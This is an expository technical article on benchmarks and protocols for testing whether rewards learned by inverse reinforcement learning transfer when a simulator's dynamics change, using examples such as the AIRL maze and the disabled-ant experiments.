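# Testing whether learned rewards transfer when an environment's dynamics change: benchmark environments and protocols

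## What a test of reward transfer does

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from recordings of an expert doing a task. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and the methods look for one under which the expert's behaviour scores well. The learned reward may keep working when the environment changes, which is one reason to learn it instead of just copying the behaviour. Tests of reward transfer check this in simulation. A researcher learns a reward in one simulated environment, alters the simulator, trains a new agent on the learned reward, and measures how well that agent performs the original task.

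### Environments, policies and rewards

The Markov decision process is by far the most popular model of the environment, according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018). It has a set of states S and a set of actions A. The dynamics T(s′ | s, a) give the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The reward r(s, a, s′) is the number the agent receives for that step, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. For a wheeled robot in a maze, the state might be the robot's position and speed, and the action might be a push on the wheels. Walls and friction are part of the dynamics. The reward might be 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

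A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its return is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. Reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and searches by trial and error for an optimal policy, which is one with the highest expected return. The dynamics and the reward are separate parts of the model, but the optimal policy depends on both. If a wall in the maze moves, the best route may change even though the reward has not.

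### Copying the expert or inferring the goal

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the expert's recorded state–action pairs by supervised learning. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain that it tends to need a lot of data because errors compound. A small mistake takes the agent into states that the recordings do not cover, where it makes more mistakes.

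Ho and Ermon's own method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains the policy by interacting with the environment. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's state–action pairs from the policy's, while the policy learns to make them harder to distinguish. GAIL again produces a policy. That policy trains on the discriminator's output, but Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that at the optimum this output is 0.5 for every state and action, so it can't be used to train a new policy.

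Arora and Doshi define inverse reinforcement learning as finding the reward that best explains an expert's demonstrations, given a Markov decision process without its reward. Any method must make an assumption about how the expert's behaviour relates to the reward, commonly that the expert acts optimally, or nearly so, taking better actions more often than worse ones.

### Why a reward might outlast a policy

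Suppose a woman walks to the station every morning over a footbridge. One neighbour memorises her turns: left at the door, right at the bakery, over the bridge. Another works out that she is going to the station. When the council closes the bridge, the first neighbour's directions lead to a barrier, but the second can find another route on a map.

Arora and Doshi credit the case for learning rewards to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued that a reward is inherently more transferable than a policy. Even a slight change in the environment, such as in how noisy the dynamics are, can make a learned policy unusable, and there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward needs no revision, because it can be used to train a new policy. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still motivate the field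 by arguing that a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics it came from, while a reward can "in principle" transfer.

The second neighbour does better only if the inference about the station was right. Someone who had watched the same walks might have concluded instead that the woman enjoys the bridge, or that she buys coffee next door to the station. All three explanations fit what she did, and they lead to different predictions only when the bridge closes or the café moves.

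### Why many rewards fit the same demonstrations

Many different rewards can explain the same demonstrations. Arora and Doshi note that a reward of zero everywhere explains any demonstration, because it makes every policy equally good. Doubling every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. A finite set of recordings may also contain no evidence about states the expert never visited.

A less obvious source of ambiguity is shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learning agent, and asked which additions leave the optimal policy alone. Their answer was additions of this form:

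r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here r is the original reward, r′ the shaped reward, s the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, and γ the discount factor. The potential Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) for the state the agent enters and subtracts Φ(s) for the state it leaves.

The footbridge example shows why shaping doesn't change the best route. Let γ = 0.9, give the bridge a potential of 10, and give home and the station a potential of 0. Stepping from home onto the bridge adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward. Stepping off towards the station subtracts 10, which is discounted to 9 because it comes one step later, so the two cancel. In general, the shaping terms along a path of n steps add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*). The first term shrinks towards zero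 as the path gets longer, and the second depends only on where the agent started, which no policy can influence. A learner could therefore return a reward with a large bonus for the bridge without changing the best route to the station.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse: any change to the reward other than shaping or multiplying by a positive number can alter the optimal policy, unless one knows more about the decision process. Shaping is therefore the ambiguity that remains even when one knows nothing about the dynamics. It can do damage after the dynamics change if the learned reward has the old next state built into it, as when a bonus for "walk north" is based on a bridge lying to the north.

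Knowing the dynamics of the source environment, where the expert demonstrates, creates further ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example on a slippery grid. An agent that tries to go right lands on the square directly to the right, or on the square diagonally above or below that one, each with probability one third. One reward gives 1 for each of these landings, while another gives −1 for the direct landing and 2 for each diagonal, so both average 1. If both rewards reverse these signs for leftward moves and give 0 for moves straight up or down, every action has the same average under both, and watching an expert on the slippery grid could never distinguish them. But if the floor is dry, so that "right" always means directly right, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

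Skalse and Abate prove that this is a general problem. Under the standard assumptions about how experts behave, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the learned reward is used in the environment it came from. This is no longer guaranteed if the dynamics change, even in just one state. The result is a worst case, for rewards that may depend on the next state. It shows that some reward consistent with the demonstrations will go badly wrong, but a particular algorithm may well tend to pick better ones. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

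Villin and colleagues cite results showing that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can also resolve the ambiguity. Usually, though, the learner sees the expert in only one environment.

### The test in five steps

An old way to judge a learned reward is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method and trace it back to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning. They credit Fu and colleagues with the idea of training the policy in a changed environment, which makes the method a test of transfer.

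1. Collect demonstrations. The researcher trains an expert by reinforcement learning in the source environment, using a reward that comes with the simulator, and records the expert's behaviour. This true reward stays hidden from the learner.
2. Learn a reward from the recordings.
3. Change the dynamics. Fu and colleagues moved the wall of a maze, and in a second task disabled two legs of a four-legged robot. The result is the target environment. The task, and with it the true reward, stays the same.
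4. Retrain. A new policy starts from nothing in the target environment and trains on the learned reward, which no longer changes.
5. Score the new policy by the true reward. The researcher runs it and adds up the true rewards it collects in an episode. That sum is its true return.

Arora and Doshi conclude that the last step should compare how much true reward each policy earns, even though the researcher has both rewards and could compare them number by number. Rewards with quite different numbers can have the same optimal policy, and rewards that differ in only a few places can produce very different behaviour. Counting how often the new policy picks the right action is not much better, because one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task. Villin and colleagues measure suboptimality, which is the true return of the best possible policy in an environment minus the true return of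 the policy trained on the learned reward, so zero is a perfect result. Their version also includes a term for the policy's randomness.

The procedure requires a known true reward for scoring, so it is mostly suited to simulators rather than to settings such as human driving, where the driver's true reward is unknown.

A true return means little without reference scores. On a standard pendulum task with no change of dynamics, the method of Fu and colleagues scored −204.7, while a random policy scored −654.5 and the expert scored −179.6. The method therefore covered about 95 per cent of the gap between the random policy and the expert. Ho and Ermon reported their results on this kind of scale, with the random policy at 0 and the expert at 1.

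A transfer test needs different reference points, because the expert learned its behaviour in the source environment and may fail in the target. A random policy still gives the lowest score, or close to it. For the upper reference point, researchers train a policy in the target environment on the true reward. This policy, called the oracle, gives the score one could hope for if the learned reward were perfect. Policy transfer belongs between the two. It is the score of a policy trained in the source environment and run unchanged in the target, so it measures how well the old behaviour works without retraining. If policy transfer already scores close to the oracle, the test leaves little room for the learned reward to do better.

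### Lucky rewards

A retrained policy can match the oracle even if the method has not recovered the reward. Gleave and colleagues give a small example in which an agent can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. An agent trained on the learned reward goes to A and gets a perfect score. If A then becomes unreachable, an agent trained on the same reward goes to C, the worst of the three.

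Whether a test catches this error depends on what the tester changes. If the tester blocks one road to A but leaves another open, the retrained agent takes the detour and scores perfectly again. Blocking every road to A exposes the error in the same reward. A lucky reward, such as this one in the first test, is one that is wrong but scores well because the chosen target environment does not expose the error.

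*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions (2022)* attributes this kind of luck to a limit of the rollout method, which tests only the transitions that the trained policy goes through. These may not include the ones where the learned and true rewards differ. In the extreme case, a test can have no power at all. Gleave and colleagues imagine an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. Every policy there has the same expected return, so every reward has a suboptimality of zero.

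Low scores are also ambiguous. Reinforcement learning can fail to find a good policy even for a perfect reward, so the score alone can't distinguish a bad reward from a bad training run. Gleave and colleagues call a low score for a good reward a false negative, and a high score for a bad reward a false positive. False positives are more troublesome because researchers tend to recheck disappointing results but usually report good ones without further checks.

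Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to a set of possible dynamics, if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every member of the set. Ideally, a good test result would show that a reward meets this strict standard. But a test tries only one or a few members of the set, so a high score could mean either that the method recovered the true reward or that it found one that happens to work under the dynamics tested.

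## The maze and ant experiment that later tests copy

Many transfer tests copy a set of experiments from 2017, in which Fu, Luo and Levine tested their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). On their project page, they compare the usual practice of judging a learned reward in the environment where it was learned to "testing on your training set", since a reward learned in a laboratory may have to work in a home. They ran three tests in which the task stayed the same but the dynamics changed. The first used small random decision processes, the second a maze with a wall that moves, and the third a four-legged robot that loses the use of two legs.

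### The method under test

Like GAIL, AIRL trains a policy against a discriminator. The difference is in the discriminator's formula:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, and g and h are learned functions. Once the policy matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL. But D can only be 0.5 if exp(f) equals π(a|s), so f still contains information about which actions the expert prefers. The two h terms have the form of shaping, with h as the potential. The function h is meant to absorb the shaping and leave the reward in g, so that the researcher can keep g and discard h after training.

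Fu and colleagues also ran a version in which g could depend on the action, which their theory predicted would transfer badly. They proved that if the true reward depends only on the state, then a state-only reward that is correct in the source environment is correct under all other dynamics. The proof requires that any two states in the source environment be linked by a chain of states in which each state and the next can both be reached in one step from some common state. They also proved a converse, that a reward correct under all dynamics must be state-only. These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's worst case, which concerns rewards that may depend on the next state.

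A three-state example from the proof shows how a reward that depends on the action can fail when the dynamics change. From the starting state S, action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B, and the agent returns to S from either one. The true reward is +1 in A and −1 in B. A learner could instead assign the +1 to choosing a and the −1 to choosing b, and the best policy would still be to choose a. If the dynamics then change so that a leads to B and b leads to A, an agent trained on the action-based reward still chooses a and collects a true reward of −1 on every visit to B.

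### Random decision processes

The first test was small enough for the researchers to check the learned reward directly. They generated Markov decision processes with 16 states, 4 actions and random transition probabilities. The agent always started in state 1 and earned a reward of 1 for any action in state 0. From each process they learned a state-only reward and a state–action reward. They then replaced the transition probabilities with new ones and computed the best policy for each learned reward.

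The state-only reward matched the true reward up to a constant that doesn't affect the best policy, and its policy performed optimally under the new dynamics. The state–action reward measured how much better each action was than the expert's average choice under the original dynamics, and its policy did only slightly better than random actions under the new ones.

This is the clearest result of the three, because the researchers could compare the learned and true rewards state by state. The method recovered the true reward, so its good score wasn't luck. The conditions were also ideal, because the true reward depended only on the state, a table could represent any state-only reward exactly, and the researchers could compute the best policy rather than find it by trial and error.

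### The moving wall

In the second test, a point mass (a dot that moves around a plane) has to reach a goal in a small maze. A wall stands between the start and the goal. The point mass must pass the wall on the left in the source environment and on the right in the target environment.

An agent that repeats the old movements runs into the wall. Fu and colleagues report that transferred policies did this, and that state–action rewards also encouraged new agents to take the old path. Only agents trained on AIRL's state-only reward reached the goal consistently.

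The researchers also plotted the state-only reward across the maze and found little shaping in it. This is some evidence that AIRL had learned where the goal was, although a plot is a less strict check than the comparison in the 16-state test. Fu and colleagues conclude on the project page that the reward works "no matter where the wall is placed", but they report scores for only one new wall position.

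### The disabled ant

The third test changes the agent's body but not its surroundings. The agent is the "ant", a standard simulated robot. Farama, the organisation behind the Gymnasium library of test environments, describes it as a torso with four two-part legs, which a policy moves by applying torque at eight hinges. The task is to move forward, which means to the right in this simulator. Fu and colleagues used a slightly modified version, according to *f-IRL* (2020), a later paper that reuses their code.

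Fu and colleagues trained an expert ant with four working legs, which learned to run sideways, then shrank and disabled the two front legs. Qureshi, Boots and Yip, who copied the test in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), note that their disabled ant can't move sideways, so a new policy needs a different gait. The ant that Fu and colleagues retrained on AIRL's state-only reward turned its body first and then crawled on its hind legs. Their paper describes the ant as turning to face forward, while the project page describes it as turning around and crawling backwards.

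According to *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the original experiment shrank the ant's front legs and also enlarged its hind legs, which may have made it easier for the ant to learn to walk again. Fu and colleagues mention only the shrinking. If the hind legs did grow, a copy that only disables the front legs is a harder test.

### The protocol and the scores

The maze and ant tests followed the five steps described earlier. Fu and colleagues trained the expert with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. They learned four rewards from the expert's demonstrations, two with AIRL (one state-only and one state–action) and two with GAN-GCL, an earlier design whose discriminator classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps. They also trained a policy with GAIL and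 later ran that policy unchanged to get the policy-transfer score. After moving the wall or disabling the legs, they used TRPO again to train a new policy on each learned reward, and another on the true reward as the oracle.

The table gives the mean true return over five runs. Higher is better, so −8 beats −40.

| Method | Reward depends on | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
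| GAN-GCL | state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, policy transfer | no learned reward | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Oracle | true reward, not learned | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, AIRL's state-only reward came within 0.37 of the oracle, while every other method scored more than 21 below the oracle. Retraining on the other three learned rewards did slightly worse than running the old policy (policy transfer).

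The ant result is weaker. State-only AIRL was the only method apart from the oracle to get a positive score, and the researchers report that the alternatives failed to move forward at all. But its score of 130.3 is less than half the oracle's 315.5, although the ratio is hard to interpret without a random policy's score. Fu and colleagues describe their transfer results as "optimal or near-optimal", which fits the maze much better than the ant. They also acknowledge that the true reward is difficult to extract exactly in an environment as complex as the ant's. The score is the main evidence for the ant, with no direct comparison of rewards.

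GAN-GCL's low scores are weak evidence about transfer, because the method did poorly even when nothing changed. In the paper's separate benchmark on an ordinary ant, it scored 460.6, against 1,238.6 for state–action AIRL and 1,537.9 for the expert. Comparing the two versions of AIRL is more informative. The state-only version did somewhat worse than the state–action version on the ordinary ant, scoring 1,089.3, but far better on the disabled ant, as one would expect if the state–action reward had encoded the old dynamics. GAIL also did well on the ordinary ant, scoring 1,358.7, so it did not fail on the disabled ant because it had imitated the expert poorly.

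The table has no measure of spread, so an average of about 130 for the ant could come from five runs at 130 or from three at 250 and two at −49. The method would reliably find a mediocre gait in the first case but sometimes fail completely in the second. Fu and colleagues also don't explain whether each of the five runs learned a new reward or only trained a new policy on the same one.

The table also has no score for a random policy, so it is unclear whether a score of about −40 on the disabled ant reflects any useful behaviour. A random policy scored −108.1 on the ordinary ant in the separate benchmark, but that number doesn't carry over to a body with two disabled legs.

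### Training details

Fu and colleagues report in the appendix that AIRL's reward term g was linear and its shaping term h was a two-layer neural network. A linear g can represent far fewer rewards than a network, and this restriction may explain part of AIRL's success. GAN-GCL's discriminator was a two-layer network with 32 units, so the two methods differed in architecture as well as in whether they scored steps or trajectories.

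The policies were also two-layer networks with 32 units. Training included a bonus for randomness (entropy regularisation), with a weight of 0.1 for the ant and 1.0 for the maze. Each TRPO update on the ant used 10,000 steps of experience. The researchers chose the hyperparameters (settings like these that training does not adjust) by grid search, trying combinations from a fixed list.

A discriminator trains on expert behaviour as positive examples and on the policy's behaviour as negative examples. As the policy improves, the negative examples look more and more like the expert's behaviour, and the reward can lose information about earlier, clumsier behaviour. This matters little for the policy trained alongside it, which has already improved, but a new policy in the target environment starts out clumsy, so a reward taken from the end of training can be hard to learn from. To reduce the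 problem, Fu and colleagues mixed in negative examples from the previous 20 iterations, for both AIRL and GAN-GCL. Someone who repeats the experiment without this step could get a low score from what is otherwise the same method.

### Details missing from the paper

Fu and colleagues do not state how long they trained the new policies in the target environment. They give the size of a TRPO update for the ant but not the number of updates, and they give neither for the maze. The ant's 130.3 is therefore hard to interpret. It could be the best result possible with the learned reward, or the new policy might still have been improving when training stopped.

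They also don't say how they chose settings from the grid search. If they chose the settings with the highest true return in the target environment, the true reward, which the method is not supposed to see, helped select the result. Choosing by performance in the source environment would avoid most of this problem, because the target environment would not affect the choice.

The paper also doesn't say how many demonstrations the transfer tests used. It reports using 50, but only for the benchmarks without transfer. *f-IRL* used 16 for its own version of the ant test.

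The paper also doesn't give formulas for the true rewards in the maze and ant tasks, so readers can't tell from it whether those rewards depend only on the state, as the theorem requires. They also can't tell what a difference of 0.37 in the maze means in distance or time.

The README for the released code, *Implementations for imitation learning / IRL algorithms in RLLAB*, doesn't give the maze and ant settings either. Its only worked example is a pendulum task with no transfer, so readers would have to search the scripts for those settings.

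### How later papers reused the tests

Qureshi and colleagues copied both the maze and the ant test within a year. Their code, *Implementation of Adversarial Imitation Via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapts the original and splits the ant test into separate scripts for collecting expert data, learning a reward and training the disabled ant. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) again pairs a standard ant with one that has two disabled legs. In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner gets only one demonstration of an ant walking either forward or backward, and must then make the disabled ant walk in the same direction.

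Some papers reuse the published scores as well as the environments. *f-IRL* takes its AIRL and GAIL scores for the disabled ant from Fu and colleagues, after its own run of AIRL fell short of the published score. But it trains the new policies for its own method with soft actor-critic (SAC) rather than TRPO, so any gap between its scores and the published ones could come from the learned rewards or from the retraining algorithm.

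*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the same pairs of environments and adds a random policy, which the original table lacks, and policy transfer from behavioural cloning. Its oracle also trains with SAC, so its upper reference score comes from a different algorithm than the 2017 score of 315.5.

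## Choosing what to change: walls, bodies, friction and gravity

Fu and colleagues moved one wall and disabled two legs, but a simulator allows many other changes to the dynamics. A badly chosen change can make every reward look good or every reward look bad. A useful change stops the expert's old behaviour from working but keeps the task possible. It also does not change the true reward or the kinds of states and actions that the learned reward takes as input.

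*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* sorts changes into those that affect the agent and those that affect its surroundings. Changes also differ in how many steps they affect. A new wall alters the dynamics only where the agent would touch it, while a shorter leg or weaker gravity alters them at nearly every step.

### Walls

Moving a wall changes only the position of an obstacle. In the maze of Fu and colleagues, a push still moves the point mass through open space as before, so the agent can move the same way but needs a new route.

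*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses mazes with two or more barriers. If each of two barriers can have its gap on the left or the right, there are four layouts, so a tester could learn the reward in one and try it in the other three.

Venuto, Precup and colleagues (2020) built wall tests on a grid in *oIRL*. Their method extends AIRL by dividing the policy into several sub-policies, called options. In LavaCrossing, a row of lava cells separates the agent from the goal, and the only gap moves from the middle of the row to its right end. In FlowerMaze, they changed a blockade inside a maze. The agent receives no reward until it reaches the goal, and the reward is larger for a shorter route.

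*ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) puts the four-legged ant into mazes, a task known as AntMaze. It uses three maze sizes with six layouts each, and keeps the ant's body, starting point and goal the same. The ant has to walk as well as find its way, so a low score may mean that it walks badly rather than that it is heading for the wrong place.

### Bodies

A disabled leg stays in the simulation. MuJoCo, the physics engine used to simulate the ant, multiplies the policy's action at each joint by a gear ratio to get the torque. According to *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu and colleagues set this ratio to 1 for the disabled joints and 150 for the others. The policy still outputs the same number of actions, but those for the disabled legs have almost no effect. The same edit could disable a different pair of legs, which would require another gait and give the tester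 a second target environment with very little work.

Venuto and colleagues changed the length of the legs instead, using the public collection Transfer Environments for MuJoCo. BigAnt has legs twice as long as the ordinary ant's, with no extra joints. Longer legs are harder to swing with the same torque, so the timing of the old gait no longer works. The Amputated Ant has one shortened leg, so it will tend to tip or veer if it uses a gait that relies on four equal legs. The table gives the mean true return over 100 runs.

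| Policy | BigAnt | Amputated Ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | −11.6 | 134.3 |
| oIRL with two options | 4.7 | 122.6 |
| oIRL with four options | −1.7 | 167.1 |
| Trained on the true reward | 142.9 | 335.4 |

The first three rows are policy-transfer scores, and the last row serves as the oracle. Venuto and colleagues present the two tasks as tests of whether a method has learned the true reward for walking sideways, but they trained each policy on the ordinary ant and ran it unchanged on the altered one, without retraining any policy on a learned reward. They also write that their method beats AIRL on both tasks, although the version with two options scored lower than AIRL on the Amputated Ant.

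The table is useful for comparing the two changes, though it reveals little about the learned rewards. On BigAnt, the old policies scored close to zero while the oracle scored 142.9. On the Amputated Ant, AIRL's old policy still earned 40 per cent of the oracle's return. That percentage is rough without a random policy's score, but doubling the length of all the legs clearly hurt the old policies more than shortening one leg.

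Lyu and colleagues made body changes adjustable. For each of four simulated robots they restricted the range of certain joints or resized certain parts, at three levels labelled easy, medium and hard. These are their settings for the ant:

| Part of the ant | Original | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of hip joints | −30° to 30° | −24° to 24° | −15° to 15° | −6° to 6° |
| Range of ankle joints | 30° to 70° | 30° to 62° | 30° to 50° | 30° to 38° |
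| Size of front two legs | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Size of all four legs | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

An ant with stiff hips has to take shorter steps or use its ankles more. Shrinking the front two legs is the closest change to the disabled ant of Fu and colleagues, but it leaves the joints at full strength.

The amount of change each label stands for depends on the body and the part being changed. The one-legged hopper's foot shrinks to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 of its original size, while its torso grows to 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times its original thickness. On a simulated human-like hand, the fingers shrink to a half, a quarter and an eighth of their original size. It is therefore hard to interpret a claim that a reward transferred at the "medium" level without the scaling factors.

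### Friction and gravity

Lyu and colleagues also multiplied gravity and friction by 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5. They did this for the ant, the hopper, a two-legged walker (Walker2d) and a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah). Halving gravity for HalfCheetah takes one line in the robot's MuJoCo file:

```xml
<option gravity="0 0 -4.905" timestep="0.01"/>
```

The three numbers are the acceleration along the x, y and z axes, so this line replaces the usual −9.81 and leaves the direction of gravity unchanged. Friction takes more editing because each body part has its own value. To multiply the hopper's friction by five, Lyu and colleagues raised it from 0.9 to 4.5 on the torso, thigh and lower leg, and from 2 to 10 on the foot.

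Under weak gravity, a robot that pushes off as hard as before rises higher and lands later, so it has to push more gently or wait longer between steps. Under strong gravity, its motors may barely lift its body. Low friction makes its feet slide, and high friction makes them catch where they used to slide.

ODRL contains 122 altered environments: 80 for walking and running, 18 mazes and 24 for the hand. But it is a benchmark for adapting policies rather than transferring rewards, because its algorithms get the true reward in both environments and don't have to infer it. They also get plenty of experience from the source environment and a little from the target.

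It still supplies much of what a reward-transfer test needs, because Lyu and colleagues provide reference returns for a random policy and an expert in every altered environment. A tester would have to add demonstrations, a method for learning a reward from them, retraining on that reward, and the policy-transfer score.

### How large the change should be

If a change is too small, policy transfer scores close to the oracle. If it is too large, the oracle also fails, so even a completely wrong reward would appear to have near-zero suboptimality.

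The tester can check for both problems before learning any reward:

1. Run a random policy in the target environment.
2. Run the source expert there unchanged, which gives the policy-transfer score.
3. Train the oracle there on the true reward.

The share of performance that survives the change is then

(policy transfer − random) / (oracle − random)

Lyu and colleagues use the same formula, multiplied by 100, to put all their scores on one scale. Suppose the random policy scores −100, the old expert 50 and the oracle 400. The share is 150/500, or 30 per cent, which leaves 70 per cent for a learned reward to recover. A share close to 100 per cent means the change is too small. If the oracle barely beats the random policy, the change is too large and the share means little. The check adds little work because the final scoring needs an oracle anyway.

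The grid mazes of Venuto and colleagues illustrate the lower limit. In LavaCrossing, unchanged policies scored between 0.64 and 0.81, compared with 1.00 for training on the true reward. A perfect learned reward could therefore have improved on the best of them by only 0.19. In FlowerMaze, unchanged policies scored between 0.11 and 0.23, which leaves far more room for a learned reward to improve on them.

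The same change can also hurt performance more in one task than in another. AIRL's old policy earned 40 per cent of the oracle's return when the Amputated Ant only had to walk, but 14 per cent when it had to get through a maze.

*Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Yang and Xu, 2026) reports scores for seven methods at every graded level of gravity and friction in the ODRL environments. One of them, implicit Q-learning (IQL), does not adjust for the change in dynamics. It learned from a million recorded steps in the source environment and only 5,000 in the target, so its scores give a rough idea of policy transfer. In the table, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is the score of an expert trained in the target environment.

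| Robot and change | ×0.1 | ×0.5 | ×2 | ×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, gravity | 13 | 44 | 31 | 21 |
| HalfCheetah, friction | 24 | 68 | 43 | 49 |
| Ant, gravity | 11 | 11 | 38 | 32 |
| Ant, friction | 55 | 59 | 18 | 8 |
| Walker2d, gravity | 20 | 30 | 32 | 5 |
| Walker2d, friction | 6 | 68 | 73 | 5 |
| Hopper, gravity | 23 | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Hopper, friction | 26 | 25 | 10 | 8 |

The source data came from a half-trained policy, so even a harmless change would give a score below 100. *MOBODY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which used the same benchmark's data, puts that policy at about 50 per cent of expert performance. A score of 55 or more therefore suggests that the change did little damage. The ant reached that score at the two lower levels of friction, the walker at half and double friction, and HalfCheetah at half friction. These changes would probably make weak tests of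 reward transfer. But at five times the friction, the old behaviour was almost useless to the ant and the walker.

Many of the scores that Xia and colleagues list under IQL appear in Guo and colleagues' table under DARA, a method that adjusts rewards to allow for the change in dynamics, and vice versa. The averages match to two decimal places, so one of the tables probably has the two columns swapped. The patterns described here hold for both methods.

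The size of the multiplier is a poor guide to severity. The ant scored only 11 under half gravity, compared with 32 under five times normal gravity. Lyu and colleagues likewise found that almost all methods did well on the ant with the "hard" ankle restriction. The scoring scale may explain part of this. If five times normal gravity also lowers the expert's return, the same raw return becomes a larger share of it.

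The scale also doesn't show when a change is so severe that the task becomes impossible, because the expert scores 100 by definition, even if it can barely move. To check, the tester has to look at the expert's raw return and preferably watch the robot move.

Guo and colleagues report that all eight methods failed on the hopper at five times gravity, with scores between 7 and 9. The methods had only 5,000 recorded steps from the target environment and could not practise in it, whereas the expert trained there directly, so their failure doesn't mean that the oracle fails there too. A reward-transfer test that lets the new policy practise freely might still be able to use this change.

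The clearest failures of training on the true reward come from the ODRL mazes and hand tasks. Lyu and colleagues trained SAC directly in the target environments, and after five million steps it had not reached the goal in the mazes or learned anything useful with the hand. The tasks were still possible, because they got successful runs through the mazes by giving the ant intermediate waypoints, and they trained a hand policy with an algorithm that also uses experience from the source environment. Both tasks give reward only rarely, which makes them hard for SAC even without a severe change in dynamics. To tell whether the change or the rare reward caused the failure, a tester can run the same algorithm for the same time in the source environment. If it succeeds there and fails in the target, the change is the likely cause.

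### Keeping the inputs the same

A learned reward network can only process the kind of input it was trained on. For the ant, that input is a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds. If the tester deletes a leg from the simulator file, the list gets shorter and the network can't process it. The tester then has to fill in the missing numbers or translate between the old list and the new one. If the retrained policy fails, the score doesn't show whether the reward or this adjustment was at fault. Changing the set of actions causes the same problem for a reward that depends on the action.

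This is a good reason to disable a leg instead of deleting it. Lyu and colleagues also keep the sets of states and actions fixed in all their environments.

A list of the same length can still contain unfamiliar values. BigAnt can hold its torso higher than the ordinary ant ever did, and the reward network's output for such heights may be arbitrary. Such a failure is a weakness in the learned reward, but it doesn't show that the reward encoded the old dynamics. Narrowing a joint's range is safer because it mostly rules out old states instead of adding new ones. In a maze, the risk depends on what the state contains. If the state is only the agent's position, moving a wall adds little that is new, but if it is an image of the maze, the reward network's input will include a layout that was absent from training. The tester can measure how far the inputs have shifted by comparing the states the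 oracle visits with those used to train the reward.

The true reward must also still describe the intended task after the change. Guo and colleagues note that the ant's reward is based on how far its x-coordinate advances in a step, which makes sense for a body of any shape. A reward for holding the torso at a fixed height would suit BigAnt less well, because the same formula would reward a long-legged robot for crouching.

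### Whether a standard benchmark exists

Lyu and colleagues built ODRL because researchers studying policies under changed dynamics tested them in environments they had built themselves, which made it hard to tell which methods were best. Later work on that problem, including the papers by Guo and colleagues and Xia and colleagues, uses ODRL's environments.

Reward transfer does not appear to have a standard benchmark as of late 2026, though one may exist. The closest thing is the maze and ant pair from 2017. But copies of the "disabled ant" may differ in whether the hind legs were enlarged and in how weak the disabled joints are, so scores from two papers are comparable only if both made the same edits. Researchers can make this clear by publishing the altered simulator file along with the raw returns of the random policy, policy transfer and the oracle.

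## Checking that the change can expose a wrong reward

A change in dynamics can stop the expert's old behaviour from working without exposing a wrong reward. The three-state example in Fu and colleagues' proof is small enough that one can work out by hand which changes expose which errors.

In that example, action a leads from S to A, action b leads from S to B, and the agent returns to S from either one. The true reward is 0 in S, +1 in A and −1 in B. The wrong reward gives +1 for choosing a, −1 for choosing b, and 0 in A and B. Always choosing a is best under both rewards and earns a true reward of +1 per two-step cycle.

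Now suppose the tester makes each action have the other's effect 20 per cent of the time, so that a sometimes leads to B and b to A. Choosing a then earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 per cycle on average, and choosing b earns −0.6. Both rewards still favour a, so the retrained agent matches the oracle and the test doesn't reveal the error. The test reveals it only if the actions are switched more than half the time, because b then becomes the better choice. If they are always switched, the retrained agent still chooses a and earns −1 per cycle, while the oracle earns +1.

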